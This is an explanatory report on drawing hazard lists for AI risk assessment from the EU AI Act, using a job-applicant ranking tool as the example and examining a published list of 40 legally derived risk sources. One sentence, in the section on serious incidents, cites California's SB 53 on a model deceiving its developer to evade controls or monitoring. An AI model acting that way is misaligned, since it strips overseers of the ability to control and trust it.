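# Using legal requirements to identify hazards in AI risk assessment

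## What hazards are, and what AI laws ask of those who look for them

Risk assessment means working out in advance how a product or activity could hurt people, judging how likely and how serious each possibility is, and deciding what to do about it. The first step is hazard identification, or finding and listing the things that could cause harm. There is no settled view of where that list should come from for AI systems, but the law is one possible source. Legislators have banned some uses of AI, attached conditions to others and ordered companies to report certain events. These rules exist because somebody feared a harm, so an assessor can work out what danger each rule was meant to address and add it to the list.

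### A system that ranks job applicants

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a typical design for software that ranks job applicants for employers. The tool takes in CVs, skills, education, past placements and sometimes measures of cognitive, social and emotional competence. It compares these with a job description or records of earlier hiring and produces scores, a ranking such as a "top 5", or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit".

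The software company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the "provider" in EU law. The employer or recruitment agency that uses the tool is the "deployer". Recruiters read the ranking and may override it, but it is a main input to their decisions. The applicants have the most to lose from the tool, though they never operate it. The Commission worries that the tool could rank candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities lower, or exclude them.

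### Harm, hazard, risk source and risk

Harm is injury or damage to people, their rights, property, society or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk source is a property of the system, its data or its use that can give rise to a risk.

Suppose the provider trained the ranking tool on ten years of hiring decisions in which employers took on very few people with disabilities. That record is the risk source. The hazard is that the tool scores applicants with disabilities below equally able applicants without disabilities. This harms no one until an employer uses the scores to fill a shortlist and an applicant with a disability is left off because of them. The harm is discrimination and a lost chance of work. The risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity.

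The boundaries between these links are not always clear. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces part of prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management. The draft takes its definition of hazard from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing about safety in standards. Its notes allow a cyber threat to be either a hazard or the cause of one. The draft also calls the moment of exposure a "hazardous situation", which in the example begins when the employer opens the ranking.

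Its definition of harm differs from Guide 51's in a way that matters for AI. It adds interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can lead to injured health or an interference with rights. An interference counts as harm even if it leaves no one worse off. For example, if a recruiter looks at an applicant's personal information without consent, the applicant has been harmed in this sense even if she gets the job.

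The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk in the same way as above but does not define harm or hazard.

### Why the list has to be complete

If an assessor lists a hazard but misjudges its likelihood, a colleague, a test or a complaint can expose the mistake. Omitting the hazard is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the file. In the draft standard, the clause on identifying hazards comes before those on estimating, evaluating, testing and controlling risks. These later steps all work from the list of hazards, so a hazard missing from the list is likely to be missing from them too.

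Monitoring after release can reveal a hazard that the assessment missed, but by then the system has already been used on real applicants. Overlong lists also cause problems, because someone with four hundred entries to judge will judge many of them badly. Omissions are harder to correct, though, since an assessor can delete a surplus entry but cannot add a hazard that nobody thought of, or count how many are missing. Much of the argument over where to start is therefore about which omissions each starting point tends to produce.

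### The EU AI Act in outline

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, most efforts to govern AI elsewhere consisted of ethics guidelines and recommendations. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU opted for binding rules. This matters in practice for hazard identification because a provider can meet or breach a binding requirement, and an assessor can ask what would follow from a breach.

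The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that Article 5 prohibits outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, as a recent addition, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Article 6 defines high-risk systems, to which the Act's main safety duties apply. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU product law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as recruitment in point 4(a).

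Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission accepts that argument for interview-scheduling software but treats ranking tools as high-risk. Keeping a recruiter in the loop does not by itself change that, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidelines on classification.

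Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Recital 37 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists some of the legislators' concerns behind these requirements: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

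A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their systems. Their providers must supply documentation, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a term the Act links to high-impact capabilities and effects that can spread at scale. Few or none of the Act's duties apply to systems outside all these classes, but its rules may still help an assessor identify hazards in them.

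| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; the bans added in 2026 from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### What Article 9 requires, and which risks count

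Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Under paragraph 2(a) of the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must first identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Later paragraphs cover evaluation, countermeasures and testing. The word "hazard" appears only in paragraph 5, which requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, to be acceptable. The provider must therefore apply this test to each hazard it has identified.

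The Act prescribes no method for identifying risks. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which analyses the draft Act, Schuett (2023) concluded that providers would have to rely on existing techniques such as risk taxonomies, incident databases and scenario analysis. The article also proposes definitions of "known" and "foreseeable", which the Act leaves undefined. Under these definitions, a risk is known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen. "Known" covers whatever an organisation could find out with reasonable effort, so a provider could not claim to be unaware of an entry in a public incident database. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not yet occurred but can already be identified.

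Schuett's rule of thumb is that providers should put more effort into looking for hazards when the potential impact is greater, so hardly anyone could credibly call a catastrophe unforeseeable. The final text changed the draft's "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable". This lowers the duty, but it is unclear by how much, and no provider has yet had to comply with it.

Schuett also treats Article 9 as a backup for the risks that remain even when a provider meets all the other requirements. If that is right, a provider that identified hazards only from Articles 10 to 15 would miss much of what Article 9 is meant to cover.

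Several limits narrow the risks that count.

Article 9(2)(a) of the EU AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's statement of purpose also mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, which Article 9 does not list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets the Act's concept of harm as including them.

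**Intended use and misuse.** The duty to identify risks refers only to use for the intended purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse appears one step later, in paragraph 2(b), where the provider estimates and evaluates risks. Read literally, this requires providers to evaluate risks they were not required to identify. The sensible reading is that providers should look for misuse from the start, and the draft standard puts misuse under risk identification. With the ranking tool, an obvious example of misuse is a recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top five without reading their applications, although the instructions call for a review.

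Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed this limit, and Schuett noted at the time that it would reduce the set of risks for which providers are responsible. How much it excludes is arguable. If most employers in a region buy the same ranking tool, an applicant with a low score may be rejected everywhere, and it is hard to say what any single provider could reasonably design to prevent that. But "technical information" is a broad phrase, and many risks might still fall within the article because a provider could reduce them by warning deployers.

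Two other provisions have the opposite effect. Paragraph 2(c) requires providers to evaluate further risks found in monitoring data after release. Paragraph 9 requires them to consider whether the system is likely to affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The draft standard's notes on vulnerability include people whose circumstances make them depend on the system's decisions for their livelihood, which describes many job applicants.

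### Late standards and later dates

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force days before that date and postponed them to the dates in the table. The reasons given in its recital 40 are late standards and guidance, and member states' delay in setting up enforcement authorities. The provider of the ranking tool now has until 2 December 2027 to comply. A version already lawfully on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

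A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. Each standard comes with an annex that maps those requirements to its clauses, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider that searched for hazards as a cited risk management standard prescribes would have a strong claim to have satisfied Article 9, whatever hazards it missed.

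No such standard exists yet. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards in May 2023, but they missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI systems behaving stochastically and depending on their data.

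One standard, EN 18286, was published in July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. It supports Article 17, on the provider's quality management, according to the British standards body in BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). It does not provide the missing presumption of conformity for Article 9, on risk management.

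The standard meant for that purpose, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Germany's public consultation on it closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards lists publication for 30 March 2027. One annex will give examples of hazards and the harms they lead to, and many providers will probably start with those examples.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track in which, if the consultation goes well, members skip the final vote and comments wait for the next edition. If prEN 18228 takes that route, its first edition could omit a hazard even though reviewers had pointed out the omission. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how these standards are developed, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked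 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The duty on providers does not yet apply, and they have a draft to consult but no official method. For now, there are three competing starting points.

- **The law:** take each legal requirement, ask what could go wrong if nobody met it, and list the answers.
- **The system:** work out how its parts, its makers and its users control one another, and list the ways in which that control could fail.
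- **The people affected:** find out whose lives the system touches, ask them or their representatives what they stand to lose, and list that.

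## The case for taking the first list of hazards from the law

Someone who starts from the law reads the regulation provision by provision before turning to the design documents, and records the danger each provision addresses. For the job-ranking tool, her list will soon include unrepresentative training data, recruiters who trust the ranking too readily, and discrimination against applicants. She can list all of these before anyone has examined the software.

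In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) worked through Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act in roughly this way and identified 40 risk sources. The group, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, wanted to give engineers and compliance staff a list that the Act does not contain. Some arguments for starting with such a list are much stronger than others.

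### The provider has to deal with these hazards anyway

The most practical argument for starting with the law is that it avoids duplicated work. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider will have to show that its data is representative enough, that people can oversee the system and that the system can withstand attacks. This requires investigating many of the same failings that a hazard search would look for. Investigating them at the start adds little work, whereas a provider that learns late that its data includes hardly any older applicants may have to collect more data and retrain the model.

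This argument applies only to providers who will face the duty, which excludes those whose systems are outside the high-risk class and perhaps those whose tools are on the market before December 2027. It also shows only that these hazards belong on the list at some point before release, not that they are the most important or that a search should begin with them.

The law also changes, so a list taken from it needs upkeep. Article 10(5) set conditions for using sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect bias. In July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation moved these conditions to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems. The danger that applicants' health data could leak has not changed, but a list that cites Article 10(5) now refers to a deleted paragraph.

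### Who decides what counts as a harm

Suppose an employer wants software that reads its employees' emotions from their faces. An engineer can measure how often the software makes mistakes. But engineers have no special standing to decide for everyone whether reading an employee's emotions this way is wrong even when the software is accurate, because that is a question about values. The EU's legislators have answered it by prohibiting emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical and safety uses.

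Legislators have a mandate to decide what to prohibit, and they have to give reasons in public. When they banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, they explained in recital 14 of the amending regulation why the interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business was justified. A safety team that made the same decision would have no comparable mandate and would probably not publish its reasons.

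This is the best of the arguments, but legislators' authority to put a harm on the list doesn't justify excluding others. Legislators omit harms for many reasons. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains the Act's controls by two principles, precaution and proportionality. Under proportionality, a legislature may decline to regulate a real danger because the rule would cost too much. An assessor who finds nothing in the Act about a hazard therefore can't conclude that legislators considered it harmless.

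Legislators also have no special knowledge of which properties of a model lead to a harm. The Act leaves part of the value judgement to the provider. Article 9(5) requires that the risk remaining after countermeasures "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it, and in practice the provider will do so first.

### Rules written after something went wrong

Legislators often act after an accident, a scandal or a long dispute. An assessor who reads their rules can learn from events she never saw, including some at companies that would not have told her about them.

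The ban on intimate images is a recent example. The 2024 Act had no such prohibition. By 2026, "nudification" apps had spread so widely that legislators saw an urgent need for one, according to recital 11 of the amending regulation. Someone assessing an image generator today will find this harm in Article 5.

But the ban came after the apps had already hurt people, and anyone relying on the 2024 text could have overlooked the danger until then. The ban also covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoonish ones. Legislators set those limits to protect free expression, and they had no reason to think that crude fakes never cause distress. An assessor should therefore include the harm the provision addresses without restricting it to the cases the ban covers.

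The argument from experience is probably stronger for older sector-specific rules, which draw on a longer history of accidents, than for the AI Act. Much of the Act covers systems that had been in use for only a few years when legislators wrote it.

### A list that others can check

Researchers have produced many taxonomies of AI risk, which differ in what they cover and how they divide it. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) treats a structured framework as necessary for identifying risks and describes several competing ones. If two providers of ranking tools choose different taxonomies, a customer will struggle to compare their assessments. Each entry in a list taken from the law has an article number, so an auditor can ask both providers what they wrote under Article 14(4)(b), which concerns people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

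Some research already uses legal categories as a common classification scheme. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents collected from the news, assigns each incident one of the Act's four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. These levels indicate how strictly the law treats a system but very little about what happened to people, so the dataset uses an academic taxonomy with 7 domains and 25 subdomains to classify what happened.

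It is also not obvious that everyone should use the same list. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent legal definitions cause friction because those definitions determine who has to report what. It treats having several taxonomies as less of a problem, since they can answer different questions about the same incident. Users of a shared list also share its omissions. If every provider of ranking tools misses the same hazard, comparing their files will not reveal it.

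### What a small firm can afford

Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those are very small. A company with six employees may not be able to pay for a detailed model of how its system could fail, or for workshops with job applicants, but it can read the AI Act for free in any of 24 languages.

The 2026 amendments lightened several duties for such firms, which may use a simplified form for technical documentation and meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. However, Article 9 contains no exception for size, and under the amended Article 17, every provider must still respect the rigour and protection that the Act requires. A six-person company must therefore find the same risks as a multinational selling the same tool, so a cheap way to begin helps it a lot.

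The legal text is free to read, but it takes skill to work out what danger a requirement for "appropriate statistical properties" is meant to prevent. A published list such as that of Schnitzer and colleagues can save many firms from each doing this work themselves. However, the firms that gain most from a ready-made list may also be the least able to look for hazards beyond it.

### What each kind of provision yields

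Provisions differ greatly in what an assessor can get out of them.

| Kind of provision | Example from the AI Act | What an assessor can take from it | For the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Article 5: emotion recognition in workplaces | A harm | Intrusion into a person's inner life, if the tool scores emotions |
| Technical requirement | Article 10(3): training data must be sufficiently representative | A risk source | Past hiring data with few disabled applicants |
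| List of high-risk uses | Annex III, point 4(a): recruitment | A setting and the people affected | Job applicants |
| Definition of a serious incident | Article 3(49) | Consequences | A breach of anti-discrimination law |
| Documentation duty | Article 13(3)(a): the provider's contact details | Usually nothing | Nothing |

The last row includes the word "usually" because there are a few exceptions. One is Article 13's requirement that instructions describe foreseeable circumstances in which the system may create risks, since those circumstances are worth looking for when identifying hazards.

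No single row of the table contains a complete hazard. Article 10(3) identifies a flaw in the data without the injury that follows from it, and Annex III identifies the applicants but not what might happen to them. The assessor has to combine these pieces to infer the hazard, which is low scores for able applicants with disabilities. She can do this only if she knows something about how ranking tools learn from past decisions, so starting from the law still requires some knowledge of the system.

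### The definition of a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
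- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruptions of critical infrastructure or for infringements that affect people in several member states.

An assessor can work backwards from the definition, taking each result it lists and asking how this particular system could cause it. This search covers more than Article 9(2)(a), which does not mention property, the environment or infrastructure. The wider coverage makes little difference for a ranking tool, but it could add many entries for software that controls part of an electricity grid.

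The words "directly or indirectly" matter more for the ranking tool, because the tool doesn't reject anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a system as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. In one of its examples, a recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only those who passed. The system still counts as a cause even though the employer takes part in the decision.

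The same draft interprets the fundamental rights part of the definition narrowly. Providers would have to report only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That threshold may be sensible for reporting, but using it to filter hazards would be a mistake. A single applicant who is refused a job because of her disability has suffered discrimination, whether or not anyone must report it. The guidance may also change, since Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

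The definition also depends on harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard", but this report uses "hazard" differently. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, goes further than the EU definition by including some events in which nobody has yet been hurt. One of its critical safety incidents is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An assessor can take a hazard directly from that provision without working back from an injury.

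### A minimum that could become a maximum

Careful supporters of this approach do not claim that the law contains every hazard. Schnitzer and colleagues describe their list as a minimum and a starting point, and they warn against using it as a compliance checklist. They note that Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management process but does not specify any AI risk source. They infer that legislators deliberately left providers to identify these sources, and that providers may have to address far more than the other articles mention. Their list also leaves out parts of the Act, namely the prohibitions, the recitals and the rules on general-purpose models.

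An obvious objection is that people will treat the legal list as complete when it is only a minimum. A provider with a release deadline will work through the list, an auditor will confirm that each entry has an answer, and nobody will have the job of looking for other hazards.

Supporters can reply that a provider who considers only the risks behind the other articles breaks the law, because the duty in Article 9 is broader. That is a good account of the law but a weaker prediction of what providers will do. An authority can easily see that a provider has written nothing about representative data, but it has no such check for a hazard that is on nobody's list. Under paragraph 3, the provider can also argue that it could not reasonably have reduced the missing risk through design or technical information.

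A team can stop looking for hazards at the end of any list, including an academic taxonomy or its own workshop notes. The risk is greater with a list that cites article numbers, because a team can easily mistake it for the full extent of its legal duty, which few people would do with an academic taxonomy.

The better defence of the legal list is to compare it with what a firm would otherwise have done. The list is a clear improvement for a company that would have written down five hazards from memory, even if the company adds nothing to it, but it might make the assessment worse at a company whose experienced safety team spends its time on the list instead of on the system. An auditor could reduce this danger by asking every provider which hazards it found that are not on the legal list. If a provider has none, the auditor would have a reason to look more closely.

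### What would have to be true

The law can provide a common first list only if different readers derive similar hazards from the same text, and they may not. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the confusion this causes. The engineers who classified the requirements for Schnitzer and colleagues agreed least about which ones concern risks specific to AI. These engineers all came from one institution, so lawyers or disability advocates might disagree with them more than they disagreed with each other.

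Users of the list also need to know which hazards it leaves out, and they can learn this only by comparing it with hazards found in other ways. Schnitzer and colleagues left a formal comparison with existing risk taxonomies to later work. Without one, a firm that wants to search beyond the minimum has little guidance on where to look.

Finally, starting with the legal list must not make providers search less for other hazards. Providers could plausibly keep searching or stop at the list, so the question can't be settled by argument alone. It could be tested directly by giving the same system to comparable teams, some with the legal list and some without it, and counting the hazards each team finds beyond those in the law.

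## Deriving hazards from the text of the EU AI Act

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act are continuous legal prose, so an assessor has to break them down sentence by sentence to derive hazards. Schnitzer and colleagues documented each step of this process, which lets readers judge where a second team would probably get a different result.

### From 111 candidates to 87 obligations

The method comes from requirements engineering, the part of software development that specifies what a system must do. A standard in that field, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, divides a requirement into parts: who has to act, what they have to do, under what conditions, and a verb such as "shall" that shows how binding the duty is. The Act's sentences mostly fit this pattern, except in long lists, where legislators write the subject and verb once and then add points (a), (b) and (c) without repeating them. The team read each point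 as a full requirement, with the opening words carried over.

Each of the smallest numbered units, such as Article 9(5)(a), therefore counted as one candidate. The team split a unit further if it contained several blocks of text or several of these verbs. For example, Article 9(6) became more than one candidate because it requires providers to test the system and also states what the testing must ensure.

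This gave 111 candidates, and four rules removed those that impose no duty of their own on a provider or deployer. The first rule removed 4 candidates from Article 8, which only requires compliance with the articles after it. The second removed 7 permissions, which use "may". The third removed 6 sentences about the European Commission, the bodies that certify products or the Act itself, and the fourth removed 7 sentences that only introduce a list, leaving 87 candidates.

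Anyone who applies these rules to the same text should get the same count, 87. But the count depends on how legislators structured their sentences, which is a poor guide to how much each danger worried them. Article 10(2) has eight lettered points on data and so counts as at least eight obligations, while the sentence in Article 15(1) that requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity counts as one.

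### How four raters sorted the obligations

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 obligations into three categories. They put an obligation under "AI risk" if it directly addressed a danger specific to AI systems, under "process" if it required an organisation to set up or run a procedure, and under "documentation" if it required someone to write, keep or disclose something. The categories overlap, so raters could assign a second one. Article 9(1), for instance, requires providers to establish a risk management system and to document it.

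They practised on 21 of the obligations, three from each article, and revised the written instructions until their agreement reached a set threshold. Then they classified all 87 and marked each label with low, medium or high confidence, which counted as 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00. The score of a category for one obligation was

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

where w is a rater's confidence weight, and r is 1 if that rater chose the category and 0 otherwise. The category with the highest score won, and the raters settled ties by discussion.

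This rule can overturn a majority. In an invented example, three raters file a logging duty under "process" with low confidence, and a fourth files it under "AI risk" with high confidence. "Process" scores 3 × 0.33 = 0.99 and "AI risk" scores 1.00, so "AI risk" wins. If two of the three had felt medium confidence, "process" would have won easily.

The weighting makes sense if confident raters are right more often. But when engineers read a legal text, their confidence may depend more on temperament, or on having seen a technical term before. Schnitzer and colleagues do not report how often the weighting let a minority outvote the majority, so it is hard to tell whether it changed much.

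| Article | Obligations | AI risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: data and data governance | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
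| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

Article 9 adds no entries to the "AI risk" column because it mentions no risk sources. An assessor with little time should read Articles 10, 14 and 15, which contain 25 of the 27 risk sources.

### From 107 labels to 40 risk sources

Whenever a rater put an obligation under "AI risk", they also wrote a short label for the risk source behind it. For example, Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. One rater labelled the risk source "Incomplete data".

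The raters wrote 107 labels for 44 obligations. The vote had placed 17 of those 44 in another category, but the team kept their labels so as not to lose anything. This is how a risk source about poor traceability came from Article 12, which has no AI-risk obligations in the table above. Two researchers then separately merged labels with the same meaning, without knowing who had written which, and discarded any label they could not trace to the wording of the obligation. They settled their differences by discussion, and 40 risk sources remained:

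- 17 on data and its governance, such as inaccurate labels, insufficiently representative data and leaks of sensitive information
- 13 on how people and the system interact, such as automation bias (over-reliance on a system's output), overseers with too little skill, and a missing stop function
- 10 on technical failings and attacks, such as lack of robustness, data poisoning (an attacker corrupting the training data) and bias that reinforces itself through feedback loops

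The entries vary in breadth. "Vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" comes from the general opening of Article 15 and covers "Model poisoning", a narrower entry from the list of specific attacks later in that article. "Inappropriate data quantity" and "Insufficient data availability" both come from Article 10(2)(e), and many assessors would treat them as one problem. Another pair of researchers could reasonably have listed 30 or 50 entries, so the total means little. Three entries, on leaking, misusing and gaining unauthorised access to sensitive information, come from Article 10(5), which has since been deleted.

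The list also conflicts with one of the paper's conclusions. Schnitzer and colleagues write that the AI-risk obligations do not explicitly address model explainability, distribution shift (new data drifting away from the data used in development) or emergent behaviour. But one of their 40 entries is "AI output lacks interpretability", which they trace to three provisions in Articles 13 and 14, and Article 13(3)(b)(iv) refers to a system's technical capability to explain its output. They may have meant something narrower by explainability, such as understanding a model's inner workings, but they do not say so. If a recruiter cannot tell why the ranking tool ranked an applicant low, an assessor can safely treat that as a concern that comes from the law.

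### Would other readers derive the same list?

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance. The four raters scored 0.69 across the three categories. They agreed most on documentation (0.73), less on process (0.66) and least on AI risk (0.61), which just meets the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement. Agreement on AI risk matters most because the list depends on that category, but one pair of raters scored only 0.46 on it.

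If both raters in that pair had put 31% of the obligations under "AI risk", a kappa of 0.46 would mean that they disagreed about roughly 20 of the 87 obligations, which is a lot for a category that ended up with 27.

Even these figures may overstate agreement, because the 87 obligations included the 21 practice obligations, so the raters had already discussed about a quarter of the material. Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement among four engineers from one institution shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, not that the results are correct.

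Kappa also measures agreement only on the sorting. There is no comparable figure for how the raters worded their labels or how the two researchers merged them, which are the steps where readers have the most freedom.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the same duties under 11 headings to tell auditors what to check. Seven of the headings come from ethics guidelines that predate the Act, and the paper expressly allows for other ways of dividing the text. Under human oversight, it includes "user autonomy", with checks on whether users can withhold consent or switch AI functions off. The European Commission's *Article 14* mentions neither. The paper takes these checks from data protection law and an auditing manual. If an assessor counted applicants as users, this reading would add a hazard that underlies none of the 40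 entries, namely that an applicant cannot refuse automated ranking.

Most readers would probably agree on the dangers that the Act names, such as automation bias, data poisoning and feedback loops, but agree less on those they had to infer. Since one rater's label was enough to put a risk source forward, adding a lawyer or a disability advocate to the panel of four engineers would probably have lengthened the list without removing much from it. The list could therefore serve as a common minimum, although it might lack risk sources that a mixed group would have included.

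### Inverting a requirement

To invert a requirement is to ask what could go wrong if nobody met it. An assessor can do this in four steps:

1. State the duty in one sentence, including who has to do what.
2. Suppose that they fail, and describe the system, data or use that results. This is the risk source.
3. Work out what that could make this particular system do, or lead its users to do. This is the hazard.
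4. Ask who would be hurt, and how. This is the harm.

Schnitzer and colleagues' raters in effect carried out the second step and stopped there, because they wanted risk sources that apply to any high-risk system.

The second step is often close to mechanical, and the result can be as vague as the law. Ten of the 40 entries begin with "Inappropriate". Legislators like to require "appropriate" data or oversight because the same word can cover both medical software and recruitment tools, but an engineer who reads "Inappropriate data source" still does not know what to look for.

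Process duties are harder to turn into hazards. If the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants has no risk management system, it may overlook hazards of every kind, but the missing system is not itself a hazard of the tool. Missing logs are closer to a hazard, because an employer may be unable to reconstruct why the tool ranked someone last, which makes a wrongful rejection more likely to stand.

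### Five requirements applied to the ranking tool

The table inverts five requirements for the ranking tool.

| Requirement | Risk source | Hazard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 10(3): representative data | Hardly any CVs with foreign degrees in the data | The tool scores qualified people as unqualified | Lost chance of work, perhaps indirect ethnic discrimination |
| Art. 10(2)(f): examining data for bias | Career gaps that reflect maternity leave or illness | The tool marks down everyone with a gap | Indirect discrimination by sex or disability |
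| Art. 14(4)(b): awareness of automation bias | Recruiters who trust the ranking too much | Recruiters reject good applicants unread | Lost chance of work without real human review |
| Art. 15(4): control of feedback loops | A tool that learns from hires it influenced | Its rankings exclude the same people more each year | A group's growing exclusion from an occupation |
| Art. 14(4)(e): a way to stop the system | No means of halting a faulty tool | The tool keeps issuing wrong scores | Many mistaken rejections |

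The Act contains the first column and part of the second. The examples of foreign degrees, career gaps and unread applications come from knowing how hiring works. The wording of each requirement can be used to identify hazards only up to a point, and going further takes this kind of knowledge.

**Representative data.** Article 10(3) does not specify how an assessor should check whether data is representative. Suppose a provider has 5,000 past applications, 100 of them from people with foreign degrees, spread evenly over 20 kinds of job. People with foreign degrees may also make up 2% of applicants, but five examples for each kind of job are too few to train or test a system on. It is also debatable which group the data should represent. If an employer's advertisements have always discouraged women from applying, data that mirrors past applicants will reproduce the imbalance.

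The Act's wording also fits a provider that trains its own model better than one that uses a model trained by someone else. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a design that uses another company's large language model, with no further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The paper applies Article 10's requirements to the data used for testing. In such a design, much of the bias may come from training data that the provider has never seen, and better test data can only help to reveal it.

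**Examining data for bias.** Failing to examine data leaves any bias unnoticed but does not create it, so an assessor who inverts this duty still has to work out what an examination would have found. Punzi and colleagues suggest looking at postal codes, schools and employment gaps, which can indirectly reveal a protected characteristic even after the provider has removed it from the CV. An assessor who knew the Act but nothing about recruitment would have little reason to think of employment gaps.

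Article 14(4)(b) addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be enabled "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. Inverting this requirement literally gives a recruiter who does not know about the tendency. But a recruiter who knows about it may still rely too much on the ranking when they have 300 applications to review in four hours, less than a minute for each. The assessor therefore needs to ask about workload and about what happens to recruiters who depart from the ranking. STPA, a method that models who controls what in a system, leads to these questions more directly than inverting the requirement does.

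Displaying a "top 5" can make the problem worse because it implies that the fifth applicant is better than the sixth, even if the difference between their scores is statistical noise. Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider tells recruiters about these near-ties.

Article 15(4) requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. A provider of a hiring tool might instead freeze the model and release a new version every year, trained on its customers' recent hires. The loop would be slower but similar, and an assessor who derived hazards only from Article 15(4) could miss it. Article 10(2)(f) helps because it singles out cases where a system's outputs influence later inputs. Neither provision explains why the loop is so hard to detect in hiring. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so mistaken rejections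 leave no evidence for the next version to learn from.

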